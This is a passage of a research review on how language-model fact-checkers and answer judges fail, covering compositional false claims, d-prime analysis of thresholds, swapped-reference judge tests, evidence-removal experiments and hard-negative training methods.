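Liu and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that the shortcut is the models' default procedure. A verifier that always took the shortcut would accept every new claim, but GPT-4o-mini rejected half of the chart claims, and GPT-5.4 rejected about nine in ten from each source. The models may take the shortcut only some of the time, or they may try to check every part but make more mistakes on parts that require them to combine evidence.

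Larger models did better but still rejected a smaller share of the new false claims than of the standard ones. The largest model tested in the open-weight Qwen3 family, with 32 billion parameters, rejected 93.6% of the standard false claims about trials and 73.4% of the new ones, a gap of 20 points. On tables, with randomness in the model's output turned off, the gap shrank from 59.5 points for the smallest model to 8 for the largest.

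The new claims tend to be longer, so Liu and colleagues rewrote 50 standard false claims from each source in a longer, more formal style. Accuracy barely changed, which suggests that length and style don't explain the drop. They also had Gemini rephrase 50 new claims from each source to test whether GPT-5-mini judges claims in its own wording differently. GPT-5-mini caught fewer of the rephrased claims about tables (74% instead of 82%) but more of those about charts (78% instead of 66%). Rephrasing therefore had no consistent effect, although 50 claims per source are too few to rule out a modest one.

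### Giving the model the facts or their combination

A model could miss the contradiction because it overlooks the relevant facts or because it fails to combine them. To separate these causes, Liu and colleagues gave eight models extra help from the statements GPT-5-mini had written, in their original, true form:

| Added to the evidence | Effect on rejection of the new claims |
|---|---|
| Observations only | No change on trials, a slight rise on tables, a drop on charts |
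| Observations and context statements | Some improvement on all three sources |
| Observations, context statements and interpretations | Nearly perfect on trials and tables; about the same as with no help on charts |

Giving the models the relevant facts did not consistently help, so overlooking those facts is probably not the main problem. A statement combining the facts did help, at least for trials and tables. Liu and colleagues infer that the models can follow a combined statement but can't reliably produce one. They suggest that written descriptions may interfere with how the models read charts.

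However, the combined statements can reveal the answer. The false claim comes from altering a context statement or an interpretation, so the full set of statements always includes the true version of what was altered. In the breast cancer example, one context statement is that only Japanese women are eligible, and the model only has to notice that the claim conflicts with it. The near-perfect scores therefore show that models can spot a plainly stated contradiction, but not that they would combine the evidence correctly if they were given part of the reasoning.

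The models' written reasoning offers some further evidence. A language model scored the reasoning on clinical trials from 0, for checking only the prominent part, to 100, for checking every part. Across three models, reasoning that led to a correct rejection of a new claim averaged 91 to 92, compared with 64 to 71 for reasoning that led to a false acceptance. The scores are rough, since they correlated only about 0.5 with one person's scores on 50 reasoning traces. The scoring criteria also include whether the verdict follows from the gaps the model found, so a wrong verdict may itself lower the score.

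### Five prompts on one ROC curve

Liu and colleagues also tested whether better instructions would fix the problem. They gave Gemini 3.0 Flash five prompts, listed here from most lenient to strictest:

1. Split the claim into its smallest parts, and reject it only if the evidence contradicts one of them.
2. Decide whether the evidence supports the claim, but don't reject it just because evidence is missing.
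3. Decide whether the evidence supports the claim. This is the baseline.
4. Accept the claim only if the evidence explicitly supports every part.
5. Split the claim into its smallest parts, and accept it only if the evidence fully supports each one.

The results lie along a single ROC curve. With stricter prompts, the model caught more of the new false claims but also rejected more true ones. Even with the strictest prompt, it caught a smaller share of the new false claims than of the standard ones. Verma's page-grounded prompt for legal citations had a similar drawback.

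In theory, the open-world and strict rules should produce the same verdicts on these claims, because the evidence supports every part of the true claims and contradicts a part of the false ones. A verifier that reliably detected the contradictions would do well with any of the five prompts. The wording probably mattered because many claims were borderline for Gemini, and the instructions changed which verdict it gave.

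Splitting a claim into parts doesn't solve this, because the model must still judge each part correctly. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting improved accuracy when each part came with its own matched evidence. On the same dataset, splitting brought almost no benefit when every part came with the same evidence for the whole claim.

Finer splitting can also make a verifier stricter. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) compared two systems on long chatbot responses. One split each response into 1.7 parts on average. It caught 8% of the unsupported responses and wrongly rejected 6% of the supported ones. The other used about 31 parts, and caught 50% but wrongly rejected 39%. The average of the accuracies on supported and unsupported responses rose only from 50.9% to 55.5%, where guessing would score 50%.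 The systems differed in other ways, so splitting may not explain the whole change.

The trade-off doesn't appear in every model. *Beyond Blind Compliance* (2026) tested models on questions about text in images, including invalid questions that the models should have rejected. A milder instruction to check the question reduced wrongful rejections for all five models. Two versions of Gemini were at least as good as before at identifying what was wrong with the invalid questions, while two other models got worse.

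Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern when GPT-4o-mini checked its own answers to 198 difficult science questions. Their counts imply that switching from the baseline prompt to the strict one raised its rejections from 75 to 88 of the 129 wrong answers, and from 26 to 30 of the 69 right ones. The model identified the actual error in only 19 of the 75 correct rejections and 24 of the 88, so many of them were lucky. Retraining a small Qwen3 model on compositional examples also mainly made it reject more often.

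### Whether models differ only in their thresholds

Claude Sonnet 4.5 lies on the same ROC curve as Gemini 3.0 Flash. Liu and colleagues conclude that differences between model families reflect different thresholds rather than different reasoning ability. They attribute Claude's caution to safety training, although they didn't test this.

Their results for the other models allow a check of the threshold explanation. A standard measure of discrimination is d′ ("d-prime"):

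d′ = z(recall on unsupported claims) − z(false-rejection rate)

The function z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A verifier that guesses has a d′ of 0, and a verifier that is better at telling true claims from false ones has a higher d′. Changing the threshold doesn't change d′ if the support scores of true and false claims follow bell curves of equal width. On clinical trials, Gemini 3.0 Flash caught 73.9% of the new claims and wrongly rejected 13.9% of the true ones, so its d′ is 0.64 − (−1.08), or about 1.7.

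| Model | True claims accepted: trials | Tables | Charts | d′: trials | Tables | Charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 80.2% | 75.5% | 55.9% | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 83.7% | 79.0% | 78.4% | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| o4-mini | 86.1% | 84.0% | 78.9% | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.3% | 58.5% | 66.7% | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 86.1% | 87.0% | 75.6% | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
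| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.2% | 66.5% | 65.3% | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.7% | 75.0% | 52.6% | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76.2% | 65.5% | 52.6% | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.1 |

The threshold explanation fits the two models on the shared curve well: Gemini 3.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 have nearly the same d′ on all three sources. On charts, Sonnet caught 83.1% of the new claims and Gemini caught 60.6%, but Sonnet also rejected nearly half of the true ones.

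A difference in threshold can't explain the results for all the models. GPT-4o-mini has a much lower d′ than the rest, and on tables it caught fewer false claims than GPT-5.4 while also rejecting more true ones. GPT-5.4 also caught more false claims and rejected fewer true ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on all three sources, though sometimes by very little.

Each of these d′ values has a sampling error of about 0.15, so many of the differences could be due to chance. The true claims come from the original benchmarks. The models accepted true claims more often when these had the same compositional structure as the new false ones, so d′ would probably be higher with matched true claims.

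A larger study of a different task, Gupta and Tanwisuth's *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), also found that models differ in discrimination. It measured how well 13 models refused unsafe requests without refusing safe ones. The choice of model accounted for 91% of the variation in d′ that the other factors left unexplained, while the type of system prompt accounted for 8%. Prompt type had a larger effect on the threshold, accounting for 29% by the same measure. Every model refused more readily when the prompt emphasized refusing than when it emphasized answering. These results fit what happened to Gemini under the five prompts, but not the idea that models differ only in their thresholds.

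### Contradicted parts and missing parts

By definition, the evidence contradicts some part of each compositionally infeasible claim. Under the strict rule, verifiers must also reject claims with a part that the evidence doesn't mention, such as the invented claim that no patient had serious side effects. The experiments don't measure how often models accept such claims. The manual check removed many of them, since most of the claims it discarded went beyond the evidence without clearly contradicting it.

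In at least one of the published examples, the most natural reading is that the source table leaves part of the altered statement unsupported but doesn't contradict it. The table compares methods that direct a model's attention to a whole image, to marked boxes within it, or to both. The altered statement is that methods using a technique called TVmax are the most accurate in all three settings. A TVmax method scores highest for whole images and for both together, but the table has no TVmax result for boxes alone.

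Missing evidence may well be harder for verifiers to notice, as it was with PARCEL's legal claims. *InteGround* (2025) tested language models on sets of evidence with necessary pieces missing. The models often judged this evidence sufficient and did much worse than random guessing on one dataset, apparently because they filled the gaps from their own knowledge. Adding the predictions of a more conservative model helped them recognize incomplete evidence but also made them reject more evidence that was complete.

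## Correct answers paired with evidence that does not establish them

When a claim is true, a verifier can more easily fill gaps in the evidence with facts learned in training. If the answer is correct and familiar, the verifier may accept evidence that it would reject for an unfamiliar claim. These errors are harder to notice than false acceptances caused by word overlap, because the claim is true and passes a quick fact-check.

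### A near-miss test on scientific papers

*SIN-Bench* (2026) tests how well models read long scientific papers with figures. In one task, the verifier receives a paper, a question, an answer and a chain of figures and short texts offered as evidence, and decides whether the chain is enough to support the answer. The researchers built two sets of 24 items for which the right verdict is "not supported". The evidence in the easy set is plainly irrelevant. In the hard set, the answer is correct but the evidence falls just short of establishing it.

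The models rejected nearly everything in the easy set, and Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 made no errors there. The hard set was very different:

| Model | Hard items rejected, of 24 | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 0.417 | 0.24–0.61 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6 | 0.250 | 0.12–0.45 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 0.208 | 0.09–0.40 |

The other five models scored close to zero. The ranking of the top three means little, because with so few items their intervals overlap widely. But chance can't plausibly explain a fall from 24 correct verdicts to five.

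The labels are a bigger concern than the sample size. An item counted as a hard negative if a jury of three language models did not agree that its evidence was sufficient, so some of the evidence may be ambiguous rather than insufficient. The jury came from a pool that included Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5. If one of these models approved an item as a juror but was outvoted, it would probably approve the item again as a verifier and lose a point. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored highest, was not in the pool. The hard set also cannot distinguish a discerning verifier from one that is merely strict, because a verifier that rejected everything would score 1.0.

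*SIN-Bench* attributes the failures partly to "answer-driven rationalization", in which the model starts from the correct answer and finds a way to read the evidence as support. *LogicGraph* (2026) describes a similar case in formal logic. A model derived "Controlled" from "Operational" and "Dispensers" but left out the rule that connects them. A formal checker rejected the step, but the language-model judges accepted it, apparently because they supplied the missing rule.

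The near-miss test can't confirm this explanation because it has no wrong answers paired with equally close evidence. Results on the easy set count against a simple version of it. *SIN-Bench* describes the easy negatives as valid claims with unrelated evidence, so the models rejected correct answers when the evidence was irrelevant enough. Prior knowledge may matter only when the evidence looks roughly right. To measure the influence of prior knowledge, researchers need to vary what the model knows separately from what the evidence establishes.

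### Swapping the reference answer

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) did this with judges that grade answers to questions. The judge receives a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and must mark the candidate correct if it agrees with the reference. The reference serves as the evidence, so the judge should follow it even if it is false.

One question asks who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*. The original reference is Shere Khan, and the swapped reference is Bing Russell. Each question produces four tests:

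| Reference | Candidate answer | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Shere Khan | Shere Khan | Correct |
| Shere Khan | Bing Russell | Incorrect |
| Bing Russell | Bing Russell | Correct |
| Bing Russell | Shere Khan | Incorrect |

The last row pairs a true answer with a reference that does not support it. Lee and colleagues used several kinds of swap:

- **Random:** an answer of the same type from another question, such as one person's name for another's.
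- **Plausible:** a believable wrong answer written by GPT-5, such as "glaciers" instead of "volcanoes" for what Iceland is made up of.
- **Popularity:** the name of a very famous or very obscure person.
- **Evaluator knowledge:** the judge's own answer to the question, in cases where it differs from the original reference.

The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each judge lost when the swapped reference replaced the original. NQ-Open contains general questions, SciQ contains science questions, PopQA contains questions about people and other entities, and FreshQA includes questions about facts that change over time.

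| Judge | NQ-Open, random | SciQ, random | PopQA, random | FreshQA, random | SciQ, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.3 | 48.7 | 27.1 | 32.8 | 22.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 27.2 | 41.1 | 13.0 | 24.8 | 16.4 |
| GPT-5 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.8 | 48.0 | 19.5 | 27.4 | 9.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 27.6 | 41.1 | 13.6 | 23.9 | 11.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 33.4 | 59.8 | 13.5 | 26.2 | 13.2 |
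| Qwen-2.5-7B | 23.7 | 42.3 | 15.0 | 23.3 | 15.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 30.4 | 49.3 | 11.2 | 24.1 | 16.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 24.2 | 57.6 | 7.3 | 16.2 | 15.7 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 23.7 | 44.3 | 11.9 | 23.2 | 16.5 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 28.9 | 49.3 | 13.0 | 28.4 | 19.1 |
| Qwen-3-4B-think | 14.6 | 40.0 | 3.4 | 10.5 | 10.4 |
| Qwen-3-30B-think | 7.2 | 13.8 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 3.5 |

Most judges lost far more from random swaps than from plausible ones, and every judge's largest loss from plausible swaps was on SciQ. Larger models didn't always lose less, as Qwen-2.5-72B lost more than Qwen-2.5-7B on random SciQ swaps. GPT-5, the newest model tested, was almost unaffected.

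### The control that matches the judge's own answer

A judge could fail these tests because it can't follow an unusual instruction, or because its own knowledge overrides the reference. The evaluator-knowledge swap distinguishes these causes by replacing the reference with one that agrees with the answer the judge gives by itself. The instructions, format and comparison task stay the same, so a judge that can't follow the instructions should still fail. On NQ-Open, the gap between the original and swapped references nearly vanished, so the failures depend on a conflict between the reference and the judge's own knowledge.

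Two other results fit this. Judges lost more accuracy when the swapped-in person was famous than when the person was obscure. They also lost less accuracy on questions about fast-changing facts than on other questions, probably because their own knowledge of those facts is weaker.

However, conflict with prior knowledge can't be the whole explanation. In the control, the original reference is the one that contradicts the judge's answer. If conflict always caused errors, accuracy should have been lower with the original reference, and the gap should have reversed. Perhaps the judges had low confidence in these answers, since they come from questions the judges got wrong by the dataset's standard. The absurdity of the reference also seems to matter. Llama-3.3-70B lost 33.4 points on NQ-Open with random swaps and only 3.5 with plausible ones, although both kinds of swap contradicted its prior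 knowledge.

### Rejecting a match or accepting a true answer

A judge that relies on its own knowledge instead of the evidence can make two kinds of error. It can wrongly reject an answer that matches a false reference, or wrongly accept irrelevant evidence because the answer is true, even though the reference doesn't support it.

Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, give an example of the first. Their source text recommends treating toothache at home with motor oil and sandpaper, and the reference answer to whether home treatment is possible is "Yes". When an answer repeated the text's advice, GPT-4o marked it incorrect because the advice was dangerous. On 50 examples, GPT-4o's chance-corrected agreement with human annotators was 0.79, compared with 0.90 among the humans. Sun and colleagues suggest that stronger models may make worse judges, but they infer this from how GPT-5.2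 answered questions and didn't test it as a judge. GPT-5's small losses in the swapped-reference experiment are evidence against this suggestion.

Lee and colleagues report their results in enough detail to count the two errors separately. This table gives the percentages for random swaps on SciQ.

| Judge | False answer accepted, original reference | True answer accepted, swapped reference | Matching answer rejected, swapped reference |
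|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.4 | 14.5 | 86.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.3 | 18.8 | 67.9 |
| GPT-5 | 4.8 | 8.2 | 1.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 8.0 | 57.9 | 69.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 14.5 | 76.9 | 52.9 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 1.4 | 8.8 | 81.7 |
| Qwen-3-4B-think | 3.3 | 76.0 | 7.3 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 2.6 | 16.1 | 85.3 |
| Qwen-3-30B-think | 1.4 | 25.4 | 5.6 |

GPT-4o's large loss of accuracy came mostly from false rejections. It accepted 14.5% of the true answers and 14.0% of those that matched the reference, so it rejected most of both and didn't distinguish between them. A judge that replaced the reference with its own knowledge would have accepted the true answers, and Qwen-2.5-72B came closer to doing that. Qwen-3-4B-think accepted most answers that were either true or matched the reference.

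The first two columns are the best evidence here that prior knowledge causes false acceptance. In both, the candidate disagrees with the reference, so the judge should reject it, but the candidate is false in the first column and true in the second. All 13 judges accepted more of the true candidates, by margins ranging from 3 points for Qwen-2.5-7B to 73 for Qwen-3-4B-think. The comparison is imperfect because the reference is also much stranger in the second column. Lee and colleagues also didn't test fact verification, and a one-word reference is very different from a passage that a verifier has to interpret.

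### Known claims and unrelated statements

In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether models accept irrelevant evidence more readily for claims they already label as true. They took pairs of sentences, a claim and its evidence, that mentioned the same two entities, and replaced the relation in the evidence with a random one. For the claim "George Bush is a politician from Texas", the new evidence was "George Bush resided in Texas", which names the right person and place but does not establish the claim.

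Each model separately judged whether the claim was true, false or unknown. LLaMA-65B was 1.9 times as likely to accept the random evidence as establishing a claim when it had judged that claim true. The ratio was 2.2 for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 for PaLM-540B. These false acceptances closely resemble the near-miss cases in *SIN-Bench*, because the evidence is on topic but does not address the specific point.

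A manual check found that 9.6% of the random statements happened to establish the claim, so some of the apparent errors were correct verdicts. The ratios also compare different claims, and well-known claims may differ from unfamiliar ones in ways besides familiarity. The models are several generations old, but the swapped-reference results show the same tendency in some more recent ones.

### Removing the evidence over several rounds

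Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, tested dependence on evidence by taking it away. Their procedure works as follows:

1. The verifier reads a claim and a set of sentences, gives a verdict, and cites the sentences it relied on.
2. The researchers delete the cited sentences and ask again.
3. They repeat this until they have removed evidence four times.

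Once no sentence establishes or refutes the claim, the verdict should change to NEI. The main measure, immediate sensitivity, is the share of the original accuracy that disappears after the first removal:

immediate sensitivity = 1 − (accuracy after the first removal / original accuracy)

Accuracy here still means agreement with the original label, so it should fall to zero for a verifier that depends entirely on the cited evidence. The figures below are for FEVER claims, and the accuracies after removal are calculated from the reported measures.

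| Verifier | Accuracy with all sentences | After one removal | After four removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.2% | 39.3% | 19.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 80.8% | 20.1% | 1.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 83.2% | 27.5% | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.1% | 46.7% | 26.7% |

GPT-4o-mini kept about 45% of its original accuracy after the first removal, and Llama-3.1-8B kept about 56%. Deng and colleagues conclude that current verifiers rely more on their own knowledge than on the evidence. This conclusion is too strong, especially for the first removal, because the remaining sentences can still establish a claim. GPT-4o-mini's citations covered only 70% of the evidence that annotators had marked, and the annotators had not marked everything relevant.

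The fourth round is more informative. By then, Gemini and Qwen had changed nearly all their original verdicts, so many of the verdicts they kept after the first round may have rested on evidence still in the documents. GPT-4o-mini still gave its original verdict on about a fifth of the claims, and Llama on about a quarter. On SciFact and on Check-COVID, a set of claims about the pandemic, every model had lost at least 92% of its original accuracy by the fourth round. FEVER's claims come from Wikipedia, which is well covered in models' training data, but its documents may also repeat evidence more than scientific abstracts do.

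These tests come closer to measuring false acceptance than the swapped references do. The sentences left after a removal come from the same source and are often on the right topic, so a verdict that stays "supported" is a false acceptance if none of them establishes the claim. But the measures combine unchanged "supported" and "refuted" verdicts, so they can't show how many were false acceptances.

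Evidence can also change verdicts a great deal. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, Shah (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B English fact-checking articles about false claims. The model refuted 80.0% of the claims with the full evidence, 55.8% after a milder deletion of the most relevant sentences, and 16.8% with the heavier of two sets of misleading edits, so it wasn't working from memory alone. But Shah scored only claims labeled as refuted, so the results don't show how often the model accepts true claims on poor evidence.

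### Remedies in the prompt

The obvious remedy is to tell the judge to rely only on the reference. Lee and colleagues tried this on GPT-4o, along with worked examples, step-by-step reasoning, and a majority vote over several reasoned answers. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the judge lost when the references were swapped, so lower is better.

| Prompt | NQ-Open, random | SciQ, random | PopQA, random | FreshQA, random | NQ-Open, plausible | SciQ, plausible |
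|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 37.3 | 48.7 | 27.1 | 32.8 | 13.0 | 22.0 |
| Direct instruction | 22.5 | 34.1 | 18.5 | 21.5 | 11.2 | 20.2 |
| Worked examples | 33.3 | 49.2 | 25.9 | 28.4 | 15.6 | 26.6 |
| Reasoning | 40.3 | 66.2 | 15.7 | 35.0 | 8.1 | 17.8 |
| Reasoning and vote | 42.7 | 65.4 | 16.7 | 39.6 | 7.1 | 11.8 |

The direct instruction reduced the loss in every case, but most of the loss remained. Worked examples had little effect and slightly increased the loss from plausible swaps. Reasoning reduced the loss from plausible swaps but increased the loss from random swaps on three of the four datasets.

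Lee and colleagues read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and in all of them the model had overruled the reference. In the Mowgli case, GPT-4o wrote that the reference was wrong, gave Shere Khan as the right answer, and rejected the candidate that matched the reference. Asking for reasoning lets the model check the reference against its own knowledge, which isn't the task.

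Models trained to reason did better overall, but on random SciQ swaps their errors shifted from wrong rejections to wrong acceptances. Qwen-3-4B wrongly rejected 81.7% of answers that matched their evidence and wrongly accepted 8.8% of true answers that did not. The reasoning version, Qwen-3-4B-think, wrongly rejected 7.3% and wrongly accepted 76.0%. Its total accuracy was slightly higher, but it would be a much worse choice for a developer trying to prevent false acceptances. The shift was smaller in the larger reasoning model. With plausible swaps, the reasoning versions made fewer errors of both kinds.

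McKenna and colleagues also found that telling models to ignore what they knew changed little, while replacing names with labels such as "location X" worked better. On a scale from 0 (guessing) to 100 (perfect separation), the labels raised LLaMA's score from 8.1 to 34.4, PaLM's from 31.5 to 46.6 and GPT-3.5's from 10.8 to 18.8 on pairs where prior knowledge pointed to the wrong verdict. But all three models did worse on pairs where prior knowledge had pointed to the right verdict, so part of their earlier success had come from memory.

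Masking would be risky where names are ambiguous. A program that replaces "Anna Lindqvist" with "person X" in both the claim and a passage about the painter has to treat the two names as the same person, which would hide the error that a verifier needs to catch.

Sun and colleagues found that repeating the source text made models rely on it more when they answered questions. They didn't test this on judges, and it might not help with near misses, because a verifier could read the text more closely and still fill in the information it lacks.

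### Training on documents without their evidence

Deng and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B on pairs of examples with the same claim. One example contained the full document and the correct verdict. The other left out the sentences that settled the claim, so its correct verdict was "not enough information" (NEI). They used three other language models to find relevant sentences that the annotators had missed, since leaving one in the document would teach the verifier to reject real support.

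On FEVER, immediate sensitivity rose from 43.8% to 99.1%, while ordinary training on complete evidence lowered it to 10.8%. That comparison is less striking because Deng and colleagues had excluded every claim originally labeled "not enough info" (NEI), so the ordinary training apparently contained no examples of the verdict that the removal test requires.

The effect also appeared on three datasets that the verifier was not trained on, where immediate sensitivity was between 92% and 96%. With complete evidence, the verifier was about as accurate as the ordinarily trained one on FEVER and SciFact, and slightly more accurate on Check-COVID. On Climate-FEVER, it was right on 74.9% of the claims, compared with 84.5% after ordinary training. Every claim in that test is labeled supported or refuted, so the lower figure may mean that the verifier had learned to answer NEI too often. Deng and colleagues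 don't report how many of its errors were NEI answers.

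## How hard negatives are made and trained on

Deng and colleagues made their hard negatives by removing the key sentences from a document. There are several other methods, many of which come from work on rankers. A ranker is a model that scores passages by their relevance to a query or claim, so that a system can pass the best ones to a verifier. Rankers and verifiers do different jobs, but both learn little from easy negatives, and for the same reason.

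### Why easy negatives teach so little

A ranker learns from groups of passages. Each group contains one passage of real evidence, with the score s+, and one or more negatives, each with a score s−. The standard loss, which training tries to reduce, is:

L = −log( exp(s+) / (exp(s+) + Σ exp(s−)) )

The function exp turns every score into a positive number, and the fraction is the real evidence's share of the total. If the real evidence scores far above the negatives, the fraction is close to 1 and the loss is close to 0. The gradient measures how strongly each score affects the loss, and therefore how strongly training adjusts that score. *HALvest-Contrastive* (2024) derives the gradient for a negative and shows that it equals the negative's share of the total.

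Suppose the real evidence scores 2, a hard negative scores 1.5 and a random passage scores −3:

| Passage | Score | exp(score) | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real evidence | 2 | 7.389 | 0.620 |
| Hard negative | 1.5 | 4.482 | 0.376 |
| Random passage | −3 | 0.050 | 0.004 |

The hard negative counts about 90 times as much as the random passage. Without the hard negative, the random passage's share would be only 0.007, so this group would barely change the model. Many rankers divide the scores by a small number called the temperature, which widens the gap. A temperature of 0.5 would raise the ratio from 90 to about 8,100.

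Hundreds of easy negatives can together outweigh the few hard ones, according to *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026). With 300 random passages in the example, their combined weight would be more than three times that of the hard negative.

Whether a negative is easy also depends on the model. Early in training, a ranker may score a random passage almost as high as the real evidence, and it can then learn a lot from that passage. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Hard Negatives Hurt*, compared random negatives with negatives chosen by keyword search on four sets of search queries. They measured NDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when relevant passages appear nearer the top of the first ten results. The average was 62.8 with random negatives and 64.7 with the harder ones, so the ranker could learn most of what it needed for ordinary search from random negatives alone.

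A verifier usually learns with the loss −log p, where p is the probability it gives to the correct label. The gradient on that label's score has size 1 − p, so if the verifier is already 99.6% sure that a passage about a bridge doesn't support a claim about a chemist, the example produces a gradient of only 0.004.

### Why correct examples are not enough

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) prove in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* that an idealized detector typically can't succeed if it is trained only on correct examples, without negatives. Their setup has a list of possible worlds, each a set of true statements, and the detector doesn't know which world is real. It sees true statements one at a time, can check which statements a language model produces, and repeatedly guesses whether all of the model's statements are true. It succeeds if its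 guesses are all correct from some point on.

The proof shows that a detector can succeed only if it could also identify which world it is in, and few lists of worlds allow that. Suppose, for example, that the statements are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the language model produces all of them. In one possible world every number is true, and in each of the others only the numbers up to some limit are true. A detector that has received nothing above 10 for a long time must eventually conclude that 10 is the limit and that the model makes errors. But 11 may then appear, followed much later by 12, so the detector can never tell whether it has reached the limit or a larger number is still to come.

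Labeled errors make detection possible for every countable list of worlds. The detector can classify the model as error-free until it receives a statement that is labeled false and that the model produces.

The theorem is a good reason to include labeled errors in training, but it doesn't show how many are needed or how hard they should be. It concerns whether a statement is true, not whether a particular text supports it. It also assumes that the detector has unlimited time and that its labels eventually cover every possible statement.

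### Four methods and their risks

The four main methods can all be shown with the invented claim "The chemist Anna Lindqvist was born in Bergen" and the supporting passage "Anna Lindqvist, the chemist, was born in Bergen in 1975."

| Method | Resulting evidence | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Swap an entity | "Ingrid Dahl, the chemist, was born in Bergen in 1975." | The new name may refer to the same person or thing |
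| Remove part of the evidence | "Anna Lindqvist, the chemist, was born in 1975." | The remaining text may still establish the claim |
| Take a near miss from a search | "Anna Lindqvist, the nineteenth-century painter, was born in Bergen." | The search may return real support that nobody has labeled |
| Take another paragraph of the same document | "Lindqvist returned to Bergen in 2004 to lead the chemistry department." | Annotators may have overlooked support in that paragraph |

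Developers who create a negative through a swap or a removal know exactly what is wrong with the evidence. Searching a collection for negatives, called mining, produces natural text but can find only the near misses the collection contains.

Developers can also swap an entity in the claim and leave the evidence unchanged. Dong, Christodoulopoulos and colleagues (2021) did this in *Robust Information Retrieval for False Claims with Distracting Entities*, replacing the second entity in true claims with a related one. In a sample of 100 altered claims, 73 were false, 22 were unclear and five were still true. Adding such claims to the training data raised a retriever's recall on altered claims from 0.688 to 0.813. The retriever was learning to find the original evidence despite the wrong name, because that evidence refutes the altered claim. A verifier trained on the same pair needs to learn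 instead that the wrong name matters.

A language model can also write the negatives, but training on them can produce a very poor ranker. When Zhang and colleagues trained a ranker only on negatives written this way, its average NDCG@10 was 1.7. Combining three of them with 15 mined negatives gave 63.1, which was worse than using the mined negatives alone. Many of the written passages were vague or off topic. The ranker also learned to recognize the language model's style, which let it reject these passages without judging their relevance.

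Zhang and colleagues then had a language model list the requirements that a relevant passage had to meet and write negatives that each broke exactly one, for example by changing the entity or the date. The model also imitated the style of real passages from the collection. These negatives, together with an extra training term that discouraged the style shortcut, raised the average to 66.6. A verifier could probably learn the same shortcut if a language model had written only the evidence that doesn't support the claim. Having the same model rewrite some of the supporting evidence would make style a less useful clue.

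### Training on evidence with a part missing

In *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022) studied the effect of removing evidence on three small language models, BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT. They trained the models on three fact-checking datasets, FEVER, HoVer and VitaminC. HoVer's claims need evidence from several Wikipedia articles, and VitaminC pairs claims with slightly different versions of the same Wikipedia sentence.

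A program deleted whole sentences or grammatically optional parts of sentences, such as dates and adjectives, from the evidence. Human annotators then judged whether the remaining evidence was still sufficient. In 1,000 cases where all three models treated it as sufficient, the annotators found it insufficient in 430. In another 1,000 cases where all three models answered "not enough information" (NEI), the annotators agreed in 972.

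Atanasova and colleagues could therefore use the models to label new training examples without paying annotators. For each claim with sufficient evidence, they did the following:

1. They removed part of the evidence, and kept the result as a negative only if the two models not being trained both answered NEI.
2. They found another sentence in the same document that shared as many words as possible with the claim. This distractor became a negative by itself.
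3. They added the distractor to the complete evidence, which made a new supported or refuted example with the original label.

Using the distractor in both kinds of example is a good precaution, because its presence then doesn't reveal the label.

They compared two ways of training on these examples. Counterfactual data augmentation adds them to the training set with their labels. Contrastive learning adds a second loss that moves the model's internal representation of the original evidence closer to that of the evidence with the distractor, and further from those of the negatives.

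The table gives BERT's macro-F1 scores on the annotated test. Macro-F1 combines precision and recall for each label, then averages the results. A perfect score is 100.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | With contrastive learning | With augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 59.5 | 65.8 | 67.2 |
| HoVer | 58.2 | 74.9 | 75.0 |
| VitaminC | 58.5 | 62.3 | 72.9 |

Augmentation did better than contrastive learning in most cases. Scores on the datasets' original tests stayed about the same or rose slightly, so the models had not begun to answer NEI to everything.

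A further test replaced each claim's evidence with evidence from another claim, chosen because it shared many words with the claim being checked. The correct answer was then always "not enough information" (NEI), or "not supported" in HoVer. According to the paper's text, the new training improved accuracy by as much as 27 points, but the largest gain in the detailed results is 21 points, for RoBERTa on HoVer (from 78.6% to 99.7%). ALBERT lost five points on VitaminC with augmentation.

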